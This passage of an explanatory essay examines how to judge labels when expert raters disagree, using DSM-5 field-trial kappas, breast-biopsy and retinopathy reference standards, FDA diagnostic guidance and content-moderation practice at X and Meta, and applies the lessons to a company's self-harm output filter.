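On major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, the UCLA clinicians had a kappa of 0.80, slightly higher than the Mayo Clinic's 0.75, so they were not simply careless. UCLA's patients averaged 74 years old and the Mayo Clinic's averaged 48, so it may have been harder at UCLA to distinguish a mild disorder from ordinary aging. This explanation is a guess, but it fits a pattern in which people agree about severe cases and disagree about borderline ones.

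Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, which involves frequent rages and persistent irritability in children, shows a similar pattern. The center with a kappa of 0.49 assessed mainly inpatients, while the two with kappas of 0.06 and 0.11 assessed mainly outpatients. Regier and colleagues concluded that clinicians diagnose the severe form more reliably. This would have supported the equivalent of a narrow deployment, limited to severe cases. The company could likewise calculate kappa separately for teenagers and adults, and let the filter act only where its raters agree.

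### The dispute over the cut-off

In January 2012, nine months before the association published the results, the trials' chief methodologist, Helena Kraemer, and colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately examined the same patients, kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60 for diagnosing anemia from the lining of the eyelid, and between 0.07 and 0.26 for findings from a pelvic examination.

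Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that researchers had traditionally considered a kappa below 0.4 poor. Spitzer had led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, whose trials reported an overall kappa of 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed patients separately. They argued that if clinicians had achieved that in the 1970s, anything below 0.6 was now a cause for concern. They also pointed out that one of the medical studies Kraemer relied on, a study of skin infections, had described a kappa of about 0.4 as poor.

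Allen Frances, who had chaired the fourth edition, was harsher in Psychiatric Times' *Two Fallacies Invalidate the DSM-5 Field Trials* (2012), accusing the organizers of lowering the standard to prepare readers for bad news. The timing is not enough to tell whether he was right. Clarke and colleagues list October 31, 2011 as the last day of the trials at nearly every center, so the scale was published before the results but after most or all of the interviews. There is no sign that Kraemer's group chose the scale after seeing the kappas, but publishing a cut-off before the first interview would have left much less room for suspicion. The company should therefore set its own cut-off before anyone labels an output.

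Kraemer's group replied that the DSM-III figure was unreliable. Clinicians in those trials had chosen their own patients, and the organizers had trusted them to judge independently. Only three diagnostic groups had included 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas were each based on three or fewer. These problems seriously weaken the claim that clinicians could reach 0.66 in everyday practice.

Their defense of kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 was weaker. They said such values might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a little random error can hide a weak signal, but neither major depression nor generalized anxiety disorder was rare in the trials. Between 19 and 37 percent of patients had major depression at the four adult centers that tested that diagnosis, and 20 percent had generalized anxiety disorder at the center that tested it.

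Newer studies do not show that clinicians can easily do much better. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and found an alpha of 0.48, even though everyone assigned a given case received the same information. Agreement did not differ significantly between psychiatrists and trainees, or with years of experience. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano, 2018) reports kappas of 0.45 to 0.88 for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual. But in those studies both clinicians attended the same interview, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*.

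Still, the level of agreement clinicians can achieve may be lower than the level patients need. If pelvic examinations are as unreliable as Kraemer's figures suggest, that is a reason to worry about those examinations, and it doesn't make low agreement on psychiatric diagnoses acceptable.

The range that Kraemer's group had called "acceptable" also became "questionable" in the published results, and Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Field Trials Posted Online by AJP* (2012) used both words at once. The association did not commit to an action for any label, and Clarke and colleagues say the trials alone would not decide which diagnoses went into the manual. That may be sensible, since other evidence matters, but a developer who adopts such a scale should write down in advance whether a "questionable" result means a narrower release, another round of labelling or no release.

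### What a kappa of 0.2 means for one patient

Kraemer's case for accepting low kappas rests partly on a useful identity. Suppose each clinician gives a diagnosis to a share P of patients, and both give it to the same share q. Raw agreement is then 1 − 2(P − q), and chance agreement is 1 − 2P(1 − P). Putting these into the formula for kappa gives

κ = (q − P²) / [P(1 − P)]

which rearranges to q = P² + κP(1 − P). Dividing q by P gives the chance that a patient diagnosed by one clinician will get the same diagnosis from another:

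chance of a second positive after a first = κ + P(1 − κ)

For a patient whom the first clinician did not diagnose, the chance is (P − q) / (1 − P), or

chance of a positive after a negative = P(1 − κ)

The difference between the two chances is exactly κ.

| Example | P | κ | Positive after a positive | Positive after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraemer's hypothetical rare disorder | 5% | 0.20 | 24% | 4% |
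| Generalized anxiety disorder, Pennsylvania | 20% | 0.20 | 36% | 16% |
| Major depressive disorder, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 52% | 27% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 82% | 13% |
| The company's self-harm labels | 7% | 0.54 | 57% | 3% |

For the rare disorder, a first diagnosis makes a second one six times as likely, so it is informative. But about three in four people who receive the diagnosis would not get it from a second clinician. This disagreement could be tolerable if a diagnosis leads only to another appointment, but much less so if it leads straight to a prescription.

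The company can use the identity to choose a kappa cut-off that fits the filter's action. If a second rater should confirm a share t of the "harmful" labels, kappa must be at least (t − P) / (1 − P). Confirming half of them requires a kappa of 0.46, which the company's 0.54 exceeds, while confirming 80 percent requires 0.78. The company might accept the lower cut-off for showing a banner with a helpline number and require the higher one for suspending an account.

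This calculation does not detect mistakes that the raters share, and it assumes that they flag equally often. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, one rater flagged far more than the other, and the less strict rater confirmed only 58 percent of the stricter one's flags.

The identity also shows a weakness in the trials' rule about precision. Nonsuicidal self-injury, a new diagnosis for young people who repeatedly cut themselves, had a kappa of −0.03 at the one center whose result counted, where clinicians diagnosed it in about 3 percent of patients. Those numbers put the chance of a second positive diagnosis after a first at about zero, so almost certainly no patient received the diagnosis from both clinicians. The interval of −0.05 to −0.01 looks more precise than it is, because the researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, and resampling can't produce a shared diagnosis when the original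 sample has none. Another center had a kappa of 0.77, which did not count because its interval was too wide. At each center, only seven patients from the group selected for self-injury completed both interviews. A developer should therefore require a minimum number of harmful items as well as a narrow interval.

### A lower bar for what is already in use

On the pooled scores alone, the association arguably treated old and new diagnoses alike. It revised or withdrew everything below 0.20 and kept the rest, including a new childhood diagnosis at 0.25. But the stakes were different for old and new diagnoses. In *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, published in Psychiatric News, Kraemer and the task force's chair, David Kupfer, explain that the trials included major depression and generalized anxiety as reference points because their criteria were hardly changing. They admit that the low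 scores are a concern for clinical decisions, but leave the remedy to later revisions. Freedman and colleagues (2013), in *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, call depression's result "obviously a problem" and suggest that one interview may not be enough to diagnose it.

The University of Pennsylvania tested both generalized anxiety disorder and the mixed diagnosis, and their kappas differed by only 0.01 (0.20 and 0.19). The mixed diagnosis did worse elsewhere, with kappas of −0.04 at UCLA and 0.02 and 0.13 at two children's centers, so the case against it was stronger overall. But no other center tested generalized anxiety disorder, and the interval around its single result ran from 0.02 to 0.36.

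Shevlin, Hyland and colleagues (2021) point out in *ICD‐11 ‘mixed depressive and anxiety disorder’ is clinical rather than sub‐clinical* that the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, includes a similar mixed diagnosis, as did the previous edition. In their survey of 1,020 Irish adults, they found no distinct group with the mild mixture that the definition describes. People with both kinds of symptoms tended to have them severely. A category with doubtful support was therefore kept in the manual that already had it, but rejected from the one where it would have been new. This only suggests that prior use made the difference, because the two organizations also had different procedures and definitions.

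It is reasonable to set a lower bar for a diagnosis already in use. Removing depression from the manual would have disrupted care for a very large number of patients, whereas leaving out the mixed diagnosis kept things as they were. A company replacing a filter can make the same argument about disruption, but it should be careful about using low agreement to defend the old filter. If both filters enforce the same guideline, a kappa of 0.54 is as much a problem for the old one as for the new one. If the alternative is review by a single person, that person's decisions have the same weakness.

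## Disputed reference standards in pathology and medical imaging

Like psychiatrists, pathologists and radiologists disagree, sometimes about as often as they agree, even though they can examine tissue and scans, and time often shows whether a patient had cancer. Medicine has had to decide how to test and use diagnostics despite this disagreement.

### Breast biopsies

Between 2011 and 2014, a study had 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnose 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, using one slide per case. Three leading specialists had set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide independently and then meeting for four full days to settle their differences.

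The categories range from harmless to serious. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists' diagnoses that matched | Too serious | Not serious enough | The three specialists' matches before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
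| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Overall, 75 percent of diagnoses matched the reference. The specialists themselves had been unanimous on only 75 percent of the cases before they met.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that the researchers deliberately chose relatively difficult specimens. Atypia made up 30 percent of the test cases, compared with only 4 to 10 percent of real biopsies. The participants also had no shared definitions and could not order more slides or consult a colleague.

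Much of the disagreement about atypia may arise because individual pathologists are inconsistent. Pathologists who diagnosed the same biopsy twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53 percent of the time for atypia, compared with 92 percent for invasive cancer and 84 percent for DCIS, according to figures cited in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*.

Pathologists could tell, to some extent, when their diagnosis was less likely to match the reference. It matched 63 percent of the time when they wanted a second opinion and 82 percent of the time when they did not.

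The researchers suggested that patients and doctors consider a formal second opinion before starting preventive drugs, surgery or more intensive monitoring. According to AHRQ PSNet, an accompanying editorial urged pathologists to consult colleagues systematically on difficult cases. Both recommendations keep atypia as a diagnosis despite its unreliability, but add a check before anyone acts on it.

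### Vote, discussion or later outcome

A majority vote is the easiest way to combine several experts' labels, and it removes mistakes that only one of them makes. It fails when most of them miss the same thing. In one of the 240 biopsies, two of the three specialists overlooked a tiny area of invasive cancer. A vote would have recorded the case as non-invasive, but the specialists corrected the mistake when they met.

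In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much grades change when specialists discuss their disagreements. They studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded photographs of the eye on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

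The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 of 1,813 usable photographs, or about 6 percent, and the specialists settled on a more severe grade in 97 of those. The majority vote had labeled 80 of the 335 photographs in which they eventually agreed there was some disease as healthy. For moderate or worse disease, the majority vote detected 88 percent of cases, while individual specialists detected 74 to 82 percent.

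Discussion may have worked so well because graders had often missed or misread a visible detail. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist judged that 36 percent of these differences came from missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20 percent from image artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. Once one person points out a microaneurysm or a speck of dust, the others can usually see it too. The company's raters had the whole conversation in front of them and still disagreed about the answer to the 16-year-old, so they have nothing similar to point out.

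During the discussions, the specialists also found gaps in the standard definitions, for example between moderate and severe disease, and agreed on more precise boundaries. For swelling at the center of the retina, some had been applying a wider danger zone than the protocol specified, so the researchers discarded their independent grades for that condition. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A developer who settles labels through discussion should add any new rules to the guideline, as with calibration sessions.

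Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of an AI model on detecting moderate or worse disease, using both kinds of label. The score, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Model | Scored against the vote | Scored against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
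| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The models ranked in the same order against the vote and the consensus, but the choice of labels affected how large an improvement appeared. For detecting any disease, including mild disease, sharper images raised the score by only about 0.01 against the vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm could be smaller than one pixel. The voters had missed many of these lesions, so a model that learned to find them gained little when scored against the vote.

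Adjudicating images through discussion takes a lot of time, but Krause and colleagues limited it to 3,737 images, which they used to make design choices. They trained the model on about 1.7 million other images without adjudicating them. They credit the small adjudicated set with much of the model's improvement, which is plausible but hard to confirm because they also changed the model's design, its training data and the image resolution.

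A consensus can still be wrong, and a later outcome is often a better check. The breast-biopsy study reports no evidence that its panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. But outcomes may not settle what the experts disagreed about. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes 13 British and Irish experts who reviewed ten biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to agree. In all ten cases, tissue removed in a later vacuum-assisted procedure was benign, and the next annual mammogram was normal. These results don't show whether the cells in the original biopsies were atypical.

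Treatment can also hide the outcome, because once a surgeon removes a DCIS lesion, nobody will know whether it would have become invasive. If doctors follow up only patients with positive results, they will not learn how many cases the test missed.

### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews diagnostic tests before companies can sell them. Its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether someone has a condition, so the standard need not be perfect. If no reference standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to construct one, preferably before the study collects any specimens and always without using the new test's results.

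If even that is impossible, the company should report how often the new test agrees with an existing method and not call the result sensitivity (the medical term for recall). By that standard, a developer with only rater A's labels would report that the filter flagged 63 percent of the outputs A flagged. Calling this "63 percent recall" would imply that A was always right.

The FDA sets no minimum kappa in this guidance. It discourages companies from relying on any single measure of overall agreement, and gives an example in which a new test agrees with an older one on 96.5 percent of patients but finds only 68 percent of the older test's positives.

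The guidance is firmest about discrepant resolution, a shortcut in which a company rechecks only the cases where the new test and the old one disagree. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, and a reference test agrees with the new test on eight of the other nine. If the company corrects those nine results and assumes the other 211 are right, the new test appears to catch 45 of 46 sick patients, or 98 percent. But when all 220 patients get the reference test, it finds 51 sick patients, of whom the new test caught 44, or 86 percent. The old test had also missed six of the seven sick patients that the new test missed.

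Even settling the nine disagreements by coin toss would make the new test look better, because rechecking only the disagreements can add agreements but can't remove any. A developer makes the same mistake by asking a senior reviewer to check only the outputs where the filter and the raters' label differ.

Sending a panel the 60 outputs on which the company's two raters disagreed is less biased, because the filter plays no part in choosing them. But it still assumes that the raters were right about the other 940. The FDA's remedy for a similar problem is to recheck all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements.

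The company could have its panel label the 60 outputs the raters disagreed on, the 40 that both flagged, and 100 of the 900 that both passed. If the panel found two harmful outputs among those 100, the best estimate for all 900 would be 18, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 63. This range is wide, but if the panel labeled only the disagreements, the company would be assuming without checking that none of the 900 were harmful.

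FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. When clinicians set the reference labels, the manufacturer should report how many there were, their qualifications and experience, the instructions they received, and what they knew about each patient. It should also explain how it combined their opinions and dealt with inconsistencies. These clinicians should not also be the readers whose performance the study measures.

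According to the same FDA guidance, readers who notice that a test contains unusually many diseased patients may read the cases differently. Raters might likewise label differently when a set is full of suspected harm, and reweighting the results afterwards would not undo that. The FDA also discourages companies from reusing test cases. Companies that do should keep the cases from the software's developers, log every use and limit the number of uses. A public safety benchmark can't meet those conditions, because any developer can read it.

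### Double reading in breast screening

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a third radiologist or a group discussion decides. The programs operate despite these disagreements and use them to identify cases that need another look.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, reanalyzed about 200,000 German mammograms read in this way. Their figures imply that the two readers disagreed on roughly one in ten. An AI system's answers matched the final human decision on 42 percent of the mammograms where the readers disagreed and 58 percent of those where they agreed.

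This result shows little about how well the AI finds cancer, although it seems terrible. The reference was the radiologists' own opinion, and nobody checked it against which women had cancer. The comparison with a human reader was also circular. The researchers simulated a typical reader by drawing from the same labels they used as the reference, so that reader was bound to score 100 percent wherever the radiologists agreed.

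Trials can instead compare how many cancers each reading method finds. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and radiologists discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. One radiologist plus the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, while doing 44 percent fewer readings. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be chance, but the result is good evidence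 that the AI was not causing many more missed cancers.

The AI in these trials was useful because it flagged some cancers that a radiologist had missed and someone then reviewed the disagreement. Agreement with the radiologists would have been a poor way to choose it, since a second reader who always agrees with the first adds nothing. When a safety filter blocks outputs automatically, nobody reviews its disagreements with people, so they are more dangerous.

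### Keeping every expert's label

A reference standard can record how experts split on a case instead of a single answer. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, count an image that three of five experts call diseased as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. A model's precision is then the share of experts who called an image diseased, averaged over the images the model flagged.

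The way rater votes are counted can change which of two filters ranks higher. Suppose five raters label every output and each filter flags ten. Filter A flags ten outputs that three of the five raters called harmful. Filter B flags seven that all five called harmful and three that only two did. If a majority vote decides which outputs are harmful, A has a precision of 100 percent and B has 70 percent. If each flagged output instead counts as the share of raters who called it harmful, A scores 60 percent and B scores 82 percent. A company that mainly wants to block clear harm would probably prefer B.

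Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine medical tasks and found that scoring them in a way that reflected disagreement among annotators often changed their ranking, and sometimes changed which network came first. VGG-16, an old and simple network, did best on several chest X-ray tasks under this scoring. The rankings also changed less when the researchers resampled the labels. However, students rather than clinicians labeled the data for three of the nine tasks, and the researchers did not test whether the newly preferred models would be better for patients.

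Elangovan and colleagues keep the majority label but report scores separately by how divided the experts were. They compared an AI model with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. The results below are F1 scores for spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Vote among the five radiologists | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
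| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The model seems slightly better than the radiologists on the most disputed images but is far worse on the clear ones. When five radiologists split 3 to 2, a different five might easily have produced the opposite label, so even an excellent reader cannot reliably match the majority label. In the same study, an older and weaker Gemini model looked better than its successor on disputed images and worse on clear ones.

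Some of the comparisons use very little data. On the 162 unanimous images, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 for an enlarged heart and the radiologists scored 0.70, but only about six of those images showed the condition. A developer who splits results by agreement should therefore report how many harmful items are in each group.

When dermatologists disagree about diagnoses, a single accuracy score can be misleading. According to Elangovan and colleagues, David Stutz and colleagues found that ignoring uncertainty in dermatologists' diagnoses makes AI models seem more accurate than they are. In another paper, as Lionetti and colleagues describe it, Stutz and colleagues have a model return a set of possible diagnoses with a statistical guarantee, instead of a single diagnosis.

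Rankings do not always change. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used 78 cases that three dermatologists had diagnosed. They held out each dermatologist in turn and scored that dermatologist and three inexpensive AI models against the other two dermatologists. The models ranked in the same order on all four measures of agreement, though some gaps were too small to mean much with 78 cases.

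The best model did about as well as the held-out dermatologist on the strictest measure but worse on the loosest. The strictest measure required the first-choice diagnosis to match the top diagnosis of the other two dermatologists combined, and the model scored 29.1 percent to the held-out dermatologist's 28.6 percent. The loosest accepted any overlap with either of the other two dermatologists' lists, and the model scored 68.4 percent to the held-out dermatologist's 74.4 percent.

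The models were also poor at recognizing difficult cases. Their confidence in their first choice barely varied, and its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was between 0.05 and 0.18. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that clinics should not use the models' confidence ratings to decide which patients a doctor needs to see.

### Where the comparison with harm labels fails

If two radiologists disagree about a mammogram, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up will often show who was right, because an invasive tumor usually becomes apparent in time. Researchers can use those results to test the radiologists, the AI and the method of settling disputes. The company has no equivalent check for most of its 60 disputed outputs. It will rarely learn what a user did after reading an answer about self-harm. Even if it did, it could not tell whether the answer was the cause, since a user may come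 to no harm after reading dangerous advice or come to harm after reading good advice.

Blocking makes this worse because users never see a blocked answer, so nobody can observe what it would have done. Shadow mode would let the company look for later harm, but the company would have to deliver answers that its own filter had flagged as dangerous.

Some harm labels can be checked against facts. An engineer can run code in a sandbox to see whether it is malware, and a pharmacist can check whether a stated dose is lethal. For these labels, the company should test its raters against the facts and give less weight to their agreement with each other. Other labels depend on a judgment about what a chatbot ought to say, such as whether it should urge a 16-year-old to tell an adult. Better evidence about how teenagers respond would help, but people could agree on that evidence and still weigh the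 teenager's privacy differently.

The closest medical parallel to these labels is atypia, where pathologists draw a line across a continuum from normal to cancerous cells. Doctors can study whether women on one side of that line develop cancer more often, and move the line if they don't. For most contested harm labels, though, the company can only ask a panel to decide. The panel can establish what the policy requires, and a filter's decisions can be right or wrong by that standard. But the filter's agreement with the panel doesn't show that blocking an answer protected anyone.

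## How content platforms act when reviewers disagree

Social platforms have less room to delay than a pathologist, who can order another slide when unsure about a biopsy. A post is either visible or hidden while reviewers disagree about it. The company's chatbot has even less time, because the 16-year-old is waiting for an answer and the filter has to pass or block it within seconds.

Volume makes waiting even less practical. Meta says people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If careful reviewers disagreed on only one item in 10,000, they would disagree on 20 million items out of 200 billion.

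### What waiting costs

On X, and since 2025 on Meta's platforms in the United States, volunteers write Community Notes, short texts that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and it appears publicly only after raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X publishes the algorithm. In its basic form, it predicts every rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

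It estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the difference and the note's own score stays low. A note generally needs a score of 0.40 to appear, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

Suppose three-quarters of raters belong to one camp and a quarter to the other, and 75 percent of all raters find each of two notes helpful. The first note appeals to 75 percent of each camp. The second appeals to 90 percent of the larger camp and 30 percent of the smaller. A majority vote would publish both. If the two camps are equally far from the middle, the algorithm in effect averages them, which gives 75 percent for the first note and 60 percent for the second. After subtracting a typical rating of 30 percent, the scores are 0.45 and 0.30, and only the first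 note appears. The real algorithm also pulls scores toward zero when a note has few ratings, so even a good note doesn't appear until more people have rated it.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analyzed 1.76 million notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent were never published. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. Some of the unpublished notes were surely bad, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure the share of useful corrections that the system lost.

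The effect of delay is easier to measure. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note reduced reposts of a post by about 46 percent after it appeared, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12 percent, because most of the spreading happened before the note appeared.

Showing a note only when opposing camps agree on it may be acceptable, since a missing note leaves the post as it was. But a self-harm filter that acted only when opposing camps agreed would let through every answer they disagreed about, including some that most people would call dangerous.

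### Four substitutes for agreement

For decisions about removal, platforms mostly rely on a written rule, quality audits, appeals and a final authority.

| Substitute | What it mainly settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Consistency | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Quality audit | Correctness, as a senior reviewer reads the rule | Mistakes the senior reviewer shares |
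| Appeal | Some individual mistakes, and legitimacy | Wrong decisions that nobody appeals |
| Final authority | Legitimacy | Almost every other case |

A rule can settle a dispute between reviewers without changing their opinions. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it will now remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when the content itself contains signs of a threat. Reviewers now have to look for those signs, whether or not they think either movement is dangerous in itself. They may still disagree about whether a remark is threatening, but they are at least answering the same question.

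In a quality audit, a senior reviewer relabels a sample of ordinary reviewers' decisions, and the share that match becomes a quality score. This catches carelessness and misreadings of the rule. But on posts that divide careful people evenly, an ordinary reviewer will be marked wrong half the time without making a mistake. Reviewers can improve their scores by learning to predict the auditor's labels, which makes decisions more consistent whether or not the auditor is right.

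Appeals let the affected person point out what the reviewer missed, for example that they quoted a slur to condemn it. Being heard also matters to people who lose their appeals. But when reviewers are evenly split on a post, a second reviewer's decision is little better than chance, so two people with identical posts can get different results.

Appeals are also a poor measure of error. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and users appeal 20 percent of the wrong removals and 5 percent of the correct ones. The platform gets 650 appeals, 200 of them against wrong removals. If it grants only those 200, it reverses 31 percent of the appealed removals and 2 percent of all removals, but the true error rate is 10 percent.

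Appeals would help the company even less, because users can hardly defend an answer they never saw, and a teenager who received bad advice may not know there is anything to complain about.

The best-known final authority is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations, and it says it has committed to implementing 80 percent of them or exploring whether it can. That figure is generous because it includes recommendations Meta may never adopt. The Board reviews too few cases to have much direct effect on accuracy. It is useful because it publicly explains hard decisions from outside the company, and those decisions can change the rule for everyone else.

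### What counts as a mistake

Meta's main published measure of its mistakes is enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Social Media Today quotes Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta also said it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content. Roughly one removal in ten was wrong, but Meta removes so little content that these mistakes are a tiny share of the total.

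Meta still counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. None of these measures includes the harmful posts that Meta left up.

A count of mistakes can also fall because a platform removes less content. Meta reported about 50 percent fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in early 2025 but did not explain the calculation, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Over the same period, spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million. A platform that removes half as much with the same precision makes half as many mistaken removals, even though its reviewers and classifiers have not improved.

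To decide whether removals were correct, Meta has people label a sample. In its explanation of the precision metric, Meta says two people may review the same item, with a third breaking ties. It acknowledges that labelers sometimes make mistakes but says the mistakes typically don't affect the measurement.

Tiebreakers correct labelers' slips well, but when careful people disagree about a post, the outcome depends on which way the labelers lean. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 removed posts, 800 clearly broke the rules, 40 clearly didn't, and 160 are contested. If each labeler has an even chance of calling a contested post a violation, a majority of three will uphold about 80 of the 160 contested removals, and measured precision will be 88 percent. For the same 1,000 posts, measured precision would be 90.4 percent if each labeler had a 60 percent chance of calling a contested post a violation,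 and 85.6 percent if that chance were 40 percent.

Changes in how reviewers label content can change a platform's published safety figures. Meta's estimate of how often people saw adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent. The company attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples.

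### Meta's AI reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside review companies (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the new tools as built on large language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta aimed for AI to handle more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

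Meta says it will deploy a system only if the system consistently performs better than current methods. This test is sensible because it compares the new system with what Meta would otherwise use, not with perfection. In one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta says people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

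Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarizes a Guardian story from November in which Meta employees complained that the company's AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it shouldn't. They also said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more actual violations.

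Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If the statement means what it appears to mean, the AI would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90 to about 92 percent. At Meta's size that is a real gain, though about one removal in 12 would still be wrong.

Both sides could also be right. In a hypothetical case, nine in ten decisions concern widely used languages, where the AI makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than people, and the rest concern other languages, where it makes 50 percent more. If people were equally accurate in both groups, the AI would make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall. Meta says that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes includes no accuracy figures by language.

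The harder problem is that the 13 percent is measured against "actual violations", which assumes each post has a correct label. When reviewers disagree, the tiebreaker or senior reviewer decides that label. Meta's experts design, train and evaluate the AI. If they also supply the reference labels, an AI that has learned to match their judgments will score higher than outside reviewers on contested posts, even if it is no better on clear ones.

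This effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose that humans and the AI both get 5 percent of decisions plainly wrong, and that another 10 percent are contested. Human reviewers match the experts on half of the contested decisions, so their measured error rate is 10 percent. If the AI matches the experts on 63 percent of them, its rate is 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower. Nothing published shows that this happened. Meta could test it by having people outside the enforcement and training teams label a fresh sample several times, then reporting results for clear and contested posts separately.

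Meta said in March that it was also using AI to help estimate how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the model that measures harmful content misses the same content as the model that removes it, that content won't be counted in the statistics. Staff cuts add to the problem because they leave fewer people who could audit the AI and hear appeals.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research that will draw partly on early, confidential access to Meta's system and produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board expects language models to explain decisions to users better, work at a scale that people and older classifiers can't match, and spare reviewers some disturbing material. It also warns of bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language.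 It has asked the public how these systems compare with human review, how they should pass cases to people, and how outsiders should audit them.

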